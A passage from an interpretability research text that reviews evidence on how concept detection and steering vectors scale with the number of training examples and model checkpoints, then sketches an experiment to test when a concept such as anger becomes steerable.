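Wu and colleagues come closest to showing how detection and steering change together as the number of examples grows. They used ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both tasks, on ten concepts with between 6 and 144 examples. In the earlier layers tested, detection and steering both improved with more examples and then levelled off, though the trend for detection was less clear in the larger model. They measured detection by AUROC, so the curves don't show a false positive rate, and the benchmark's steering methods don't include a random vector. They also used only fully trained models. The nearest evidence on growth during training comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who tried control vectors at five checkpoints but did not vary the number of examples.

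A direct test would compute vectors from 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 pairs at each of several checkpoints and steer with each vector alongside a set of controls. Prepared texts would keep the number of pairs the same at early checkpoints. If anger became steerable earlier with more pairs, the later date would have been due to a shortage of examples. If the date stayed the same from 400 pairs to 1,600, a shortage would be an unlikely explanation.
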